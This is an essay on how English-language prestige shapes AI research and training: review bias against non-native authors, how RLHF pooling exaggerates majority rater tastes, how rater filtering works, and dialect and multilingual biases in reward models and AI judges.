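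In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) studied 76,453 reviews written between 2018 and 2024 for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They used a language model to sort the reviews' sentences into praise and criticism of clarity, novelty and other qualities, then compared papers by the share of authors at institutions in countries whose applicants Stanford requires to take an English test. Papers with a larger share of these authors received lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it, even after Lepp and Smith adjusted for the reviewer's other judgments.

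The effect was small. If the coefficients are standardized, as their size suggests, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of these authors lowered the rating by less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Country is also a crude measure of English proficiency, since Stanford's list groups India, Kenya and Nigeria with Japan. Some papers may also have been harder to follow. *Bioinformatics in Español*, which argues for more science in Spanish, accepts that a common language standardizes technical terms and prevents confusion, so a reviewer may have good reason to object to unclear English.

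Lepp and Smith's interviews with 14 people made that innocent explanation less convincing. Several reviewers said that when grammatical errors led them to guess an author wasn't a native speaker, they trusted the science less. A researcher from China graded papers more harshly when he thought their authors were in China, and avoided certain phrases in his own papers so that nobody would guess where he came from. One author said it was easier to get an area chair, who oversees the reviewers, to ignore a review in "super broken English". English therefore affects a reviewer's authority as well as an author's chances.

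Thirteen of the interviewees had grown up with a language other than English, yet most of them associated non-English computer science publications with lower quality. This supports the acceptance prediction better than the deference of image annotators does, because no client was paying these researchers to agree. However, some called their own reactions unfair, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also had a practical reason to prefer English, since the leading conferences publish in it.

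### Prestige, citations and the choice of language to study

Even a small penalty can matter near the cutoff, as in the examinations Bourdieu described. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) studies ICLR submissions with middling scores, where the organizers have the most discretion, and cites experiments suggesting that a second reading would reverse many such decisions. In 2021, the conference accepted 55.7 percent of borderline papers with an author from a top-25 institution and 45.2 percent of the rest. Across 2019 to 2025, the gap was only about 2 to 3 percentage points, before adjusting for reviewers' scores. Affiliation with a famous university can evidently help a paper, regardless of the quality of its English.

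The language a researcher chooses to study also affects the reviews their papers receive, which bears more directly on who makes benchmarks. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) collected 15,645 reviews from conferences on language technology. They looked for comments that judged a paper by the language it studied instead of its merits, such as a demand that a study of Korean also cover Japanese. They used 529 comments labeled by experts to choose an AI model to check the rest. The model flagged 14.8 percent of reviews of papers about a single language other than English, compared with 0.4 percent for papers about English.

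Reviewers can't ask a paper on English to add English, but this explains little of the gap, because that complaint made up only about a tenth of the negative comments on papers about a single language other than English. Some of the flagged reviews were also too kind, praising a paper merely for covering a neglected language. Negative comments were most common in reviews of datasets and benchmarks, at 2.2 percent, and least common for new models, at 0.7 percent. A researcher who wants easier reviews therefore has some reason to build her benchmark in English, even if her first language is Bengali. Barkhordar and colleagues didn't test whether anyone makes that choice.

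Published papers bring symbolic capital only if people notice them. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022) found that authors in North America and Western Europe had written 65 percent of papers on language technology, while authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia had written 3.7 percent. It also found that citations differed substantially by region, even among papers in comparable venues. Conference committee members also have authority, because they choose which papers to accept. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) found that, from 2020 to 2024, Asia had a smaller share of committee seats than of accepted papers at almost every conference it examined, though these conferences cover computer systems, not AI.

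English alone doesn't get many people into the leading AI conferences. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) gives figures for the papers that three of these conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted in 2025. Among papers with a known country, about 73 percent came from high-income countries, 26 percent from upper-middle-income ones, and 1 percent from lower-middle-income ones. The last group includes India, Kenya and Nigeria, where English is an official language. Low-income countries produced the equivalent of fewer than five papers out of about 12,000. Money for computers and salaries probably explains more of these differences than language does.

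There is less evidence about who gets hired. Antoine (2025), in *Lost in Translation?*, describes large pay gaps and a language imbalance in software teams that combine Brazilian or Indian workers with European or North American clients. The two could occur together without one causing the other, because a company can pay less in Brazil regardless of how well anyone speaks English. *Playing in the academic field*, based on interviews with 54 non-native speakers at British business schools, reports that being a foreigner can bring advantages as well as disadvantages.

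### Has AI made good written English cheap?

If AI lets everyone write polished English, polished English will probably lose value, as a degree does when more people have one, and people who already have other advantages will probably rely on those instead.

Researchers quickly began using ChatGPT in writing papers. Lepp and Smith cite an estimate that, by January 2024, it had substantially altered about 17.5 percent of the sentences in new computer science preprints. Its use grew faster among researchers at Chinese and continental European institutions than among those in the United States and Britain.

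The penalty at ICLR shrank after ChatGPT appeared. For authors in countries subject to the English test, the effect on ratings fell by more than a third and the effect on criticism of clarity by about half. For authors in China, the rating penalty almost disappeared. Lepp and Smith caution that only some of these changes are statistically clear, and that they can't attribute the changes to ChatGPT because, for instance, reviewers may have started using AI to write their reviews.

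Polished writing also seems to have lost some of its value as a sign of good work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined manuscripts from three repositories. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among manuscripts written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it. Signaling theory predicts this just as well as Bourdieu's theory does, because a signal that anyone can produce in seconds no longer reveals much about its sender.

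Bourdieu's account better explains how some reviewers then responded to AI-written prose. Lepp and Smith's interviewees had learned to recognize an AI style, marked by flowery phrases and words such as "delve", and some took it as a sign that the author wasn't a native speaker. Concise prose full of jargon now suggested a native speaker or an expert. One reviewer, who had distrusted papers with errors and now distrusted papers that sounded like ChatGPT, laughed at herself: "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" The American Society for Microbiology warns in *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* that software for detecting AI text may also unfairly flag multilingual authors.

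AI reviewers may respond more to a confident tone than to native-sounding English. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had language models review rewritten versions of research papers. Versions made to sound native and non-native received about the same scores, although the models praised the presentation of the native-sounding ones slightly more often. But GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored papers rewritten in a more confident tone higher than the originals. If this holds for real submissions, AI reviewers could let authors worry less about grammar while rewarding those who sound confident. Bourdieu's idea of authoritative speech is closer to confidence than to correct grammar.

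It is harder to show that native speakers' advantage has moved to speech. Amano and colleagues found that experienced non-native speakers wrote in English as quickly as native speakers, but that non-native speakers took longer to prepare talks throughout their careers. About half of the early-career Japanese and Spanish scientists often or always avoided giving talks in English. Tools that correct manuscripts are also little help in answering questions from an audience, so speech has probably become a larger part of the remaining advantage. But this single survey can't show whether speaking well matters more than it did.

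As for networks, one of Lepp and Smith's interviewees said that senior students and a supervisor used to help rewrite papers, but now gave only general comments and didn't correct the grammar. Several others described less support. They got better sentences without owing anyone a favor, but lost some of the contact through which junior researchers become known. The evidence on credentials is also inconclusive, because the large advantage that prestigious universities had at ICLR in 2021 predates ChatGPT.

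Discussion in languages other than English was becoming more common on GitHub well before ChatGPT. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that its share rose from 4.2 percent in 2015 to 8.2 percent in 2019 and 11.3 percent in 2025, so more than half the growth came before 2020. They detected mainly languages in non-Latin scripts, so these figures leave out most Spanish and Portuguese. Function and class names remained almost entirely English. In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024), students who asked AI for code found it easier to express themselves in their own languages but often got better results in English. Newer models may have narrowed that difference.

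### Masakhane

In 2018, African institutions accounted for 5 of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main language-technology conferences, according to *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). Researchers founded Masakhane in 2019 to build translation systems for African languages. *Lanfrica* (2020) counted 144 Masakhane members from 17 African countries, the United States and Germany.

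Masakhane tries to give people some of the social capital that their institutions don't provide. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) describes how members coordinate through GitHub and the chat service Slack, and how newcomers receive mentoring in return for taking part. The members also refused to let one person collect the symbolic capital that comes with being first author. In an early paper, *Masakhane* (2020), they randomized the order of authors "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order" and listed the mathematical symbol ∀, meaning "for all", in place of a first author to represent the whole community.

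*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that Masakhane has helped organize workshops at leading AI conferences every year since 2020. Judging from its output, the group probably works mainly in English. It publishes in English, and most of its early translation benchmarks, which covered 39 African languages, started from English text. Some members work with French, including on translation between French and Fon, a language of Benin, so English may be a third language for them.

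People fluent in both an African language and academic English are therefore well placed to speak for Masakhane abroad, like the bilingual priests and teachers who connected French villages with Paris. Masakhane differs from Bourdieu's villages because its members use their English to make their other languages more useful. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns, however, that companies with more data and computing power could use the group's datasets and tools to improve their own products and give little back to the languages' speakers.

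## How does training turn divided judgments into one standard?

InstructGPT's screened raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, yet the reward model had to give every answer a single score. The usual method assumes that all raters share preferences and sometimes choose against them by chance. If their tastes differ, the score reflects the mix of people who supplied the comparisons, and later training can exaggerate the tastes that prevail in that mix.

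### From votes to a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers X is a logistic function of the difference between them:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. If X scores one point higher, the probability is 73 percent, and a lead of two points makes it 88 percent.

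Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. Suppose a share p of all comparisons between X and Y favor X. The scores that best explain these choices are the ones for which the formula gives exactly p, which means that

r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the pooled preference. If 60 percent of comparisons favor X, it equals ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Training pushes a real reward model toward these values, but the model scores far too many answers to match every one exactly.

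A score difference of 0.41 can come from very different groups of raters. Every rater might be nearly indifferent and pick X six times out of ten, or 60 percent of them might always pick X and the rest never do. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), the reward model describes a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices, and who may not resemble any actual rater.

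### From a score to a habit

The AI system then learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. In theory, the best it can do is

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the system close to the starting model, while a small one lets the scores dominate. With no penalty at all, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, a preference of 51 to 49 is enough to make the system give the majority's answer every time. They call the loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

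In an invented example with two groups of raters, group A prefers answer X to answer Y 70 percent of the time, and group B prefers X 20 percent of the time. The starting model is equally likely to write either answer. If B supplies 20 percent of the comparisons, the pooled preference for X is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20, or 60 percent.

| B's share of comparisons | Pooled preference for X | How often the model writes X, β = 1 | How often the model writes X, β = 0.1 |
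|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 30% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 12% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' division. With β = 0.1, training raises their odds to the tenth power, so 1.5 to 1 becomes about 58 to 1.

When B's share rises from 30 to 50 percent, the pooled preference for X falls by only ten points. But at β = 0.1, X's share of answers falls from nearly nine in ten to about one in eight. In a team of 40 who all do the same amount of work, the change in B's share would mean replacing eight people. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or the developer changing its instructions. A supplier could cause such a shift by recruiting in a different country for reasons unrelated to taste.

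The example makes training look more exact than it is. It assumes the reward model learns the pooled preference perfectly, training reaches the theoretical optimum, and only two answers are possible. Developers can stop training early, which weakens the effect. Shared instructions would also bring the two groups' judgments closer together. β only has meaning relative to the scale of the scores, so 0.1 isn't a standard setting, although it is one of three values Xiao and colleagues tested.

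The assumption that both answers start out equally likely matters most. Suppose the starting model writes Y 99 times for every X. If 60 percent of comparisons favor X, the trained model still writes X less than 2 percent of the time with β = 1, and only 37 percent with β = 0.1. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair. They suspect that differences in length were partly responsible, since longer answers are usually less probable. A strong penalty can therefore preserve habits that the model learned from text before any rater saw its answers, and a weak one can exaggerate the majority's taste, but neither protects a minority of raters.

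Like the examinations Bourdieu described, training with a small β can turn a slight difference into a large one. But the formula favors whichever taste is more common in the pool, prestigious or not. If group B were graduates of famous universities and supplied a fifth of the comparisons, their taste would almost disappear. Unless hiring or instructions have already tilted the judgments toward prestigious English, the mathematics therefore doesn't support the prediction that finished models favor it.

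Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Suppose six users find X slightly more useful than Y, at 0.6 against 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while four others find X nearly useless, at 0.1 against 0.9. If everyone reliably picks the answer they find more useful, X wins 60 percent of the comparisons. But average usefulness is 0.40 for X and 0.66 for Y, so a system that always wrote Y would be 1.65 times as useful to these ten people as one that always wrote X. Gölz and colleagues define a training method's distortion as the largest such ratio it can produce. They proved that no method can eliminate distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Standard RLHF can do much worse than the best available method, especially when the penalty is in place.

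### Combining ratings before training

Developers often collect several judgments of the same answer and reduce them to one label. If they do this by majority vote, they exaggerate any lean among raters before the reward model is trained. For example, if 60 percent of a large pool of raters prefer X, a random panel of five will have a majority for X 68 percent of the time. Using one rater per pair keeps the share of labels favoring X at 60 percent on average, but then nobody can tell which pairs were controversial. Keeping only the pairs on which all five raters agree raises that share to 88 percent and discards more than nine-tenths of the pairs.

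Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much these choices matter. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed on 85 percent of the answers. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

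| How they combined the ratings | Fall in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged and rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Some of these differences probably come from the amount of data, because requiring full agreement left few answers to learn from. But averaging worked better than majority voting, even though both gave each answer one label, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The test measured only toxicity, so it can't show whether the models kept any other minority tastes.

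Ali and colleagues also found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered the score by 0.084. The two experiments used different amounts of data, but in this study the method of combining ratings seems to have mattered more than whether men or women supplied them. Raters don't normally choose that method, so it gives developers another way to influence the standard.

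### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers have good reason to remove raters who aren't paying attention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a person who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the typical rater in that dataset was also inconsistent, giving scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the near-identical exchanges they saw.

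Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of a consistency filter on *PluriHarms*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. To measure consistency, they sorted the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much those scores varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

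In a simulation with panels of five, the verdicts on 17 of 150 prompts (about 11 percent) changed when the researchers used only the consistent half, and 11 changed when they used only the inconsistent half. Together, these changes come to 18.7 percent, and the paper doesn't explain its figure of 18.6 percent. Even at 11 percent, a routine quality check could change one verdict in nine, mostly by favoring stricter raters. A model trained on the filtered verdicts would probably refuse more requests.

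The measure may also penalize careful judgment. Prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who distinguishes between them will give more varied scores than one who finds the whole subject alarming. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model. They also point out that a consistency check can't detect when raters understand the criteria differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass.

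Removing outliers makes sense when raters stand in for the designers, but Coyne warns that it can erase minority preferences when raters are meant to represent a population.

### Do these filters remove second-language raters?

Consistency filters may remove second-language raters more often than native speakers, though no study appears to have tested this. In one test, raters scored two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The requests meant the same thing but were worded differently. Even so, 24 percent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, and one gave them 100 and 0. A rater who knew the technical phrase in one request but not the other could easily do this, and would look inconsistent because of a gap in vocabulary.

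Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, which counts against the idea that such filters mostly remove one kind of person. But their analysis of *PluriHarms* didn't include first language, and everyone in that dataset lived in the United States and had passed an English literacy test. The finding is therefore weak evidence about raters in Nairobi or Manila who read English instructions as a second or third language.

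Survey research gives indirect evidence. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) cites a finding that attention checks leave too few young and less educated participants. Its researchers therefore avoided such checks, but they admitted only people whose first language was English. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) excluded self-declared non-native speakers even from an experiment on generated images. These rules excluded people directly by language, without a consistency filter.

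If a filter removed more second-language raters, the effect could be large. In the invented example, suppose B supplies 40 percent of the comparisons, and a filter removes 10 percent of A's raters and 40 percent of B's. B's share would fall to about 31 percent, and with β = 0.1 the model would write X about 86 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Screening applicants for agreement with researchers could have the same effect before the work begins.

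Researchers could test this by giving raters the same consistency check in English and in their strongest language. If a rater failed only in English, the problem would be the language of the test rather than the rater's judgment. A developer that needs judgments of English text might still prefer other raters, but it would know that language was the reason for rejecting these.

### Can training preserve disagreement?

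One approach, from Xiao and colleagues, replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the system's answers match the proportions implied by the reward model. Their first version matched the proportions in theory but often produced nonsense. A revised version applied the idea only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and it reduced the mismatch by 29 and 41 percent on two small models. In the two-group example, a perfect match would give X 60 percent of the time, but a member of group B would still get Y only 40 percent of the time, despite preferring it in 80 percent of comparisons. The proportions would still be determined by hiring.

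Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons across the whole pool, instead of using a single score. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method has the lowest possible worst-case distortion when each person makes one comparison. But with only two answers and no penalty, it always chooses the majority's favorite, so it wouldn't help group B or the four users who found X nearly useless.

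Other researchers train the reward model to estimate disagreement along with the average score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that this is hard to do from comparisons alone, because different combinations of average and disagreement can produce the same 60 percent preference for one answer. Its method for separating the two beat rival methods on four sets of real preference data. Knowing that people disagree could make a system more cautious, but someone still has to decide which answer it should give.

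If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can learn a separate reward for each group and then average them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers this average the natural choice for a single system serving everyone. Unlike pooling the comparisons, averaging gives more weight to groups with stronger preferences. In the invented example, when B supplies 40 percent of the comparisons, pooling produces a tie. Averaging the two groups' log-odds with the same 60/40 weights gives Y a slight lead, and with β = 0.1 the model writes X 39 percent of the time.

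Developers could also give each group its own answers. With β = 0.1, A's members would get X and B's would get Y almost every time. This suits most of them, but it repeats the original problem inside each group, because the 30 percent of A's choices that favored Y now have almost no effect on the answers A's members get. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also keeps the groups' preferences separate while learning rewards. It tested this on 60 simulated raters, whom the researchers had assigned to groups that liked concise, detailed or technical answers. Real people aren't already sorted into such groups, and most belong to several at once.

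Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that handles overlapping groups and needs only one comparison per person. It trains one system that varies its answers according to the user's groups. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group could have been 28 percent more satisfied with the best single choice for that group, compared with 8 percent under the new method. A second test used ratings generated by a language model, so neither test used people's judgments of AI answers.

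The method also requires the developer to list the groups in advance and to know each user's membership, both during training and afterwards. People whose group isn't on the list get no guarantee of their own. To guarantee the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1 percent of the raters as for the whole population, a developer would need about 100 times as many raters in total. The developer could therefore have to recruit many more speakers of a rarely hired language before the method helped them.

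Groups may also be a poor guide to taste. In *PluriHarms*, people's backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in harm scores, or 7 percent when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Much of the rest came, by design, from differences between the prompts. Safety models predicted a person's scores better when adapted to that person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for going further and learning each user's preferences, because no way of combining different preferences is neutral. It points out that someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a system that is wrong for them in all three.

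Personalization would reduce the hired raters' influence on style. It is less suitable where a company won't let users set the rules, such as for requests for dangerous information. It also needs evidence of what each user likes, which new users haven't supplied. Until they do, they get the default, which still depends on which raters the developer hired and how it combined their judgments.

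## Which languages and dialects do reward models and AI judges favor?

The prediction that reward models favor standard English is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers can give a reward model the same answer in two kinds of English and compare the scores. For African American Language, the result depends on whether a program or a person wrote the text. Comparisons between languages go against the prediction. In one 2026 study, reward models gave English the lowest scores of 23 languages. Even where a reward model favors standard English, the preference may come from its initial training on text (pretraining) rather than from its raters.

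### The same answer in two kinds of English

Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language, also called African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, the usual standard of American writing. They started from RewardBench, a widely used English test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions, because changing words in code can break it, and kept 1,843 prompts.

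A program then rewrote the prompts and answers using ten grammatical rules, such as dropping "is", and ten rules that respelled words to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the variety had checked both sets of rules in earlier research. They thought the respelled texts kept their meaning well (4.69 out of 5) but sounded only moderately natural (3.01).

Mire and colleagues gave both versions to 17 popular reward models, with between 1.8 and 20 billion parameters, that had done well on RewardBench. All 17 picked the better answer less often when the text was in African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN. It reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner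 iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored the standard versions of the same answers higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is a moderate to large gap. But the program had produced some odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", which might have lowered the scores because they look like typing errors.

The researchers also used 2,365 texts that people had written in African American Language, mostly tweets, each paired with a human translation into standard English. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no clear difference. The tweets had no prompts and don't resemble chatbot answers, so this test is further from how developers use reward models. But of the two tests, only this one used sentences that people actually wrote, and it doesn't show a general preference for standard English.

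Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored an answer in standard English above one in African American Language. It is less clear whether users would object to this preference. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Bourdieu might have seen this as the same respect for the approved language that he described as shared evenly across French society. But the speakers may simply dislike a machine imitating how they talk.

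*The Dialect Tax* (2026) makes a simple dialect penalty seem even less likely. Every reward model it tested favored standard English on some kinds of task and African American English on others, though most had an overall preference for one of the two. Word fragments that appeared only in the dialect versions scored higher, on average, than those that appeared only in the standard versions.

Language models show a more consistent pattern when they rate people's writing. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models tended to give tweets in African American English lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones, although the prompts didn't mention dialect. That result fits more closely with Bourdieu's claim that listeners judge the speaker along with the words. But the models were rating traits, and an AI judge that grades answers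 for accuracy might behave differently.

### What the models learned before anyone rated them

American and British spelling show how a preference can arise without anyone expressing it. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in text used to train language models. In a large collection of web pages, the American form accounted for an average of 75 percent of uses in spelling pairs and 67 percent in vocabulary pairs. American forms were more common in all six collections they checked, and ten language models all predicted American forms more easily than British ones in the same contexts.

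American forms were also more common in the data for later training, making up 76 percent of the matches across 21 public datasets and 81 percent in those for preferences, reward modeling and safety. The higher share may come from the models rather than the raters, because raters usually compare answers that a language model wrote. The counts also cover all the text in the data, whether or not a rater preferred it. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would have to check whether American spellings are more common in the answers raters preferred than in those they rejected.

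British English also has prestige, and both standards are prestigious under the prediction. The large amount of American text therefore explains the preference for American English better than Bourdieu's theory does.

Something similar may happen with African American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six language models gave standard continuations a higher probability even when the preceding text was in African American English. The models varied more when they had to choose between a standard continuation of such text and an African American English one. Phi-4 chose the standard one 60 percent of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the African American English one 63 percent of the time. This test can't isolate the influence of pretraining text, because at least one of the six, DeepSeek-R1, had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

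*The Dialect Tax* compares reward models from the Allen Institute for AI. One built on the base version of Llama 8B favored standard English by an average of 0.41 points. One built on a version already trained to follow instructions favored African American English by 0.19 points. If both reward models learned from the same preference data, changing the starting model was enough to reverse the preference. Neither Bourdieu's theory nor an explanation based only on pretraining text predicts that reversal.

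A dialect penalty can have a large effect on training, because answers in two varieties can compete for the same prompt. In the previous section's two-answer example, a lead of about 0.2 points with β = 0.1 made the model write the favored answer 88 percent of the time. But most chatbots rarely write African American Language unless someone asks for it, so the penalty would mostly reinforce this tendency.

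### Accuracy outside English

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate for *M-REWARDBENCH*, their first broad test of reward models in languages other than English. People then checked the translations and removed prompts that contained several errors or depended on ideas specific to English.

In a test of 25 models, AI judges were about 3 percent less accurate on average in other languages than in English. Ordinary reward models and models trained directly on preferences were more than 8 percent less accurate on average. The largest drops were 6 percent for AI judges and over 13 percent for the other two types.

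Accuracy varied across languages much more for some models than for others. GPT-4 Turbo's ranged only from 82 percent in Persian to 85 percent in French. Tülu 2, a smaller open model, scored 74 percent in German but 58 percent in Persian, when guessing would have given 50. Models usually did better in languages with more digital text. Accuracy dropped least on reasoning questions. For several of the specialized reward models, it dropped most on ordinary chat, which matters here because chat depends more on style.

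Poor translation accounted for part of the gap, since a model can misjudge an answer that was garbled in translation. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percent when Google Translate replaced a weaker translation system.

The benchmark also treats the better answer in English as the better answer in every language. When native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked a sample, they agreed with the English choice 80 to 87 percent of the time at first, and 94 to 98 percent after Gureja and colleagues refined the data. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to errors by annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. They discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the safety questions were meant to test. This is a sensible way to build a safety test, but it measures how well a model applies an English benchmark's standard in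 Hindi and can't show whether Hindi speakers would have chosen a different standard.

*CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent Skywork reward model and a recent Qwen judge both outperform the models in the original test. The gap with English may not have closed, however, since English accuracy may have risen too. *mR3* (2025), which trained multilingual reward models, still described existing ones as worse outside English. The benchmark also includes no languages with far less available text than Persian, such as Yoruba or Swahili.

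### Why a less familiar language can score higher

Accuracy measures whether a model prefers the right answer, but not whether it grades different languages equally strictly. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four AI judges the same questions and answers in English and 22 other languages. The judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric in each language.

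The same content earned about half a point more in the highest-scoring languages than in the lowest. The AI judges scored Hindi and Hebrew highest, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. After the researchers put the reward models' scores on a common scale, English ranked last. The less web text a language had, the higher its reward-model scores tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). Hindi and Hebrew have less web text than some of the other languages tested, but much more digital text than most of the world's languages.

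Two other AI judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages on safety questions was 1.28 points. Neither judge is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

By contrast, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites three studies in which AI judges could give higher scores to answers in higher-resource languages. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the judge, the questions or the instructions. Translation is another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues describe the M-RewardBench texts as professional human translations, but its makers say they used Google Translate and human checks. If the translations changed the answers' length or tone, the content wasn't quite the same across languages.

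Accuracy on same-language pairs can't detect this kind of bias. Suppose a reward model gives a good English answer 2 points and a bad one −1, and gives the Hindi versions 5 and 2. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is perfect, but the bad Hindi answer scores the same as the good English one. A developer's filter that blocks every answer scoring below 1 would then block the bad English answer but let the bad Hindi one through.

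In both English and Ukrainian, one reward model correctly preferred an answer that challenged the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the threshold.

The mathematics also suggests that raters didn't introduce this bias on purpose. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice. If both answers are in Hindi, adding three points to each leaves the prediction unchanged, so comparing Hindi answers with each other can't correct a model that scores Hindi three points too high. Only comparisons across languages could correct it, and raters would rarely have reason to make them. The extra points probably come from the starting model or from accidents of training, though Zhou and colleagues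 didn't test reward models at different stages.

The researchers attribute the differences in scores between languages to uncertainty. They measured how improbable each complete answer was under the underlying language model, and found that reward models gave higher average scores to languages in which answers were more improbable (rank correlation 0.81). A model trained on little good Hindi writing may lack a strict standard for judging Hindi answers, whereas it has many examples against which to judge English ones.

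This measure might partly reflect length, which earlier research has linked to reward-model scores. Models break words in less familiar languages into more pieces, which makes the whole answer look less probable. When the researchers averaged over the pieces, the differences between languages almost disappeared. But other signs of uncertainty, such as greater variation in an AI judge's verdicts when it repeated its reasoning, were also associated with higher scores.

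Uncertainty can't fully explain the scores either. Language still affected them after Zhou and colleagues adjusted for how improbable the answers were, and within a single language, more improbable answers to chat questions mostly got lower scores, not higher ones.

That last result may explain how a reward model can penalize a dialect of English and still give Hindi high scores. Unusual wording would lower an answer's score within English, while a language less familiar to the model would raise the scores of all answers in that language. Both studies tested the reward model BTRM-Qwen-2-7B. It favored standard English in both of Mire and colleagues' datasets, and in Zhou and colleagues' data it gave higher scores to languages where its uncertainty was higher. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

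### Who benefits from a generous grade?

A generous grade helps the person who wrote the text, but it can harm someone who relies on it. If an AI judge that is lenient toward Hindi marks essays, a student writing in Hindi may gain half a point over one writing in French. But if a reward model with the same leniency screens answers for safety, Hindi speakers see more bad answers.

Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages, at the middle of each reward model's scores on each kind of task. The share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One model accepted 23 percent of English answers to safety questions and 67 percent of Ukrainian ones, although it picked the better answer 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. (Rounding makes this gap look like 44 points.)

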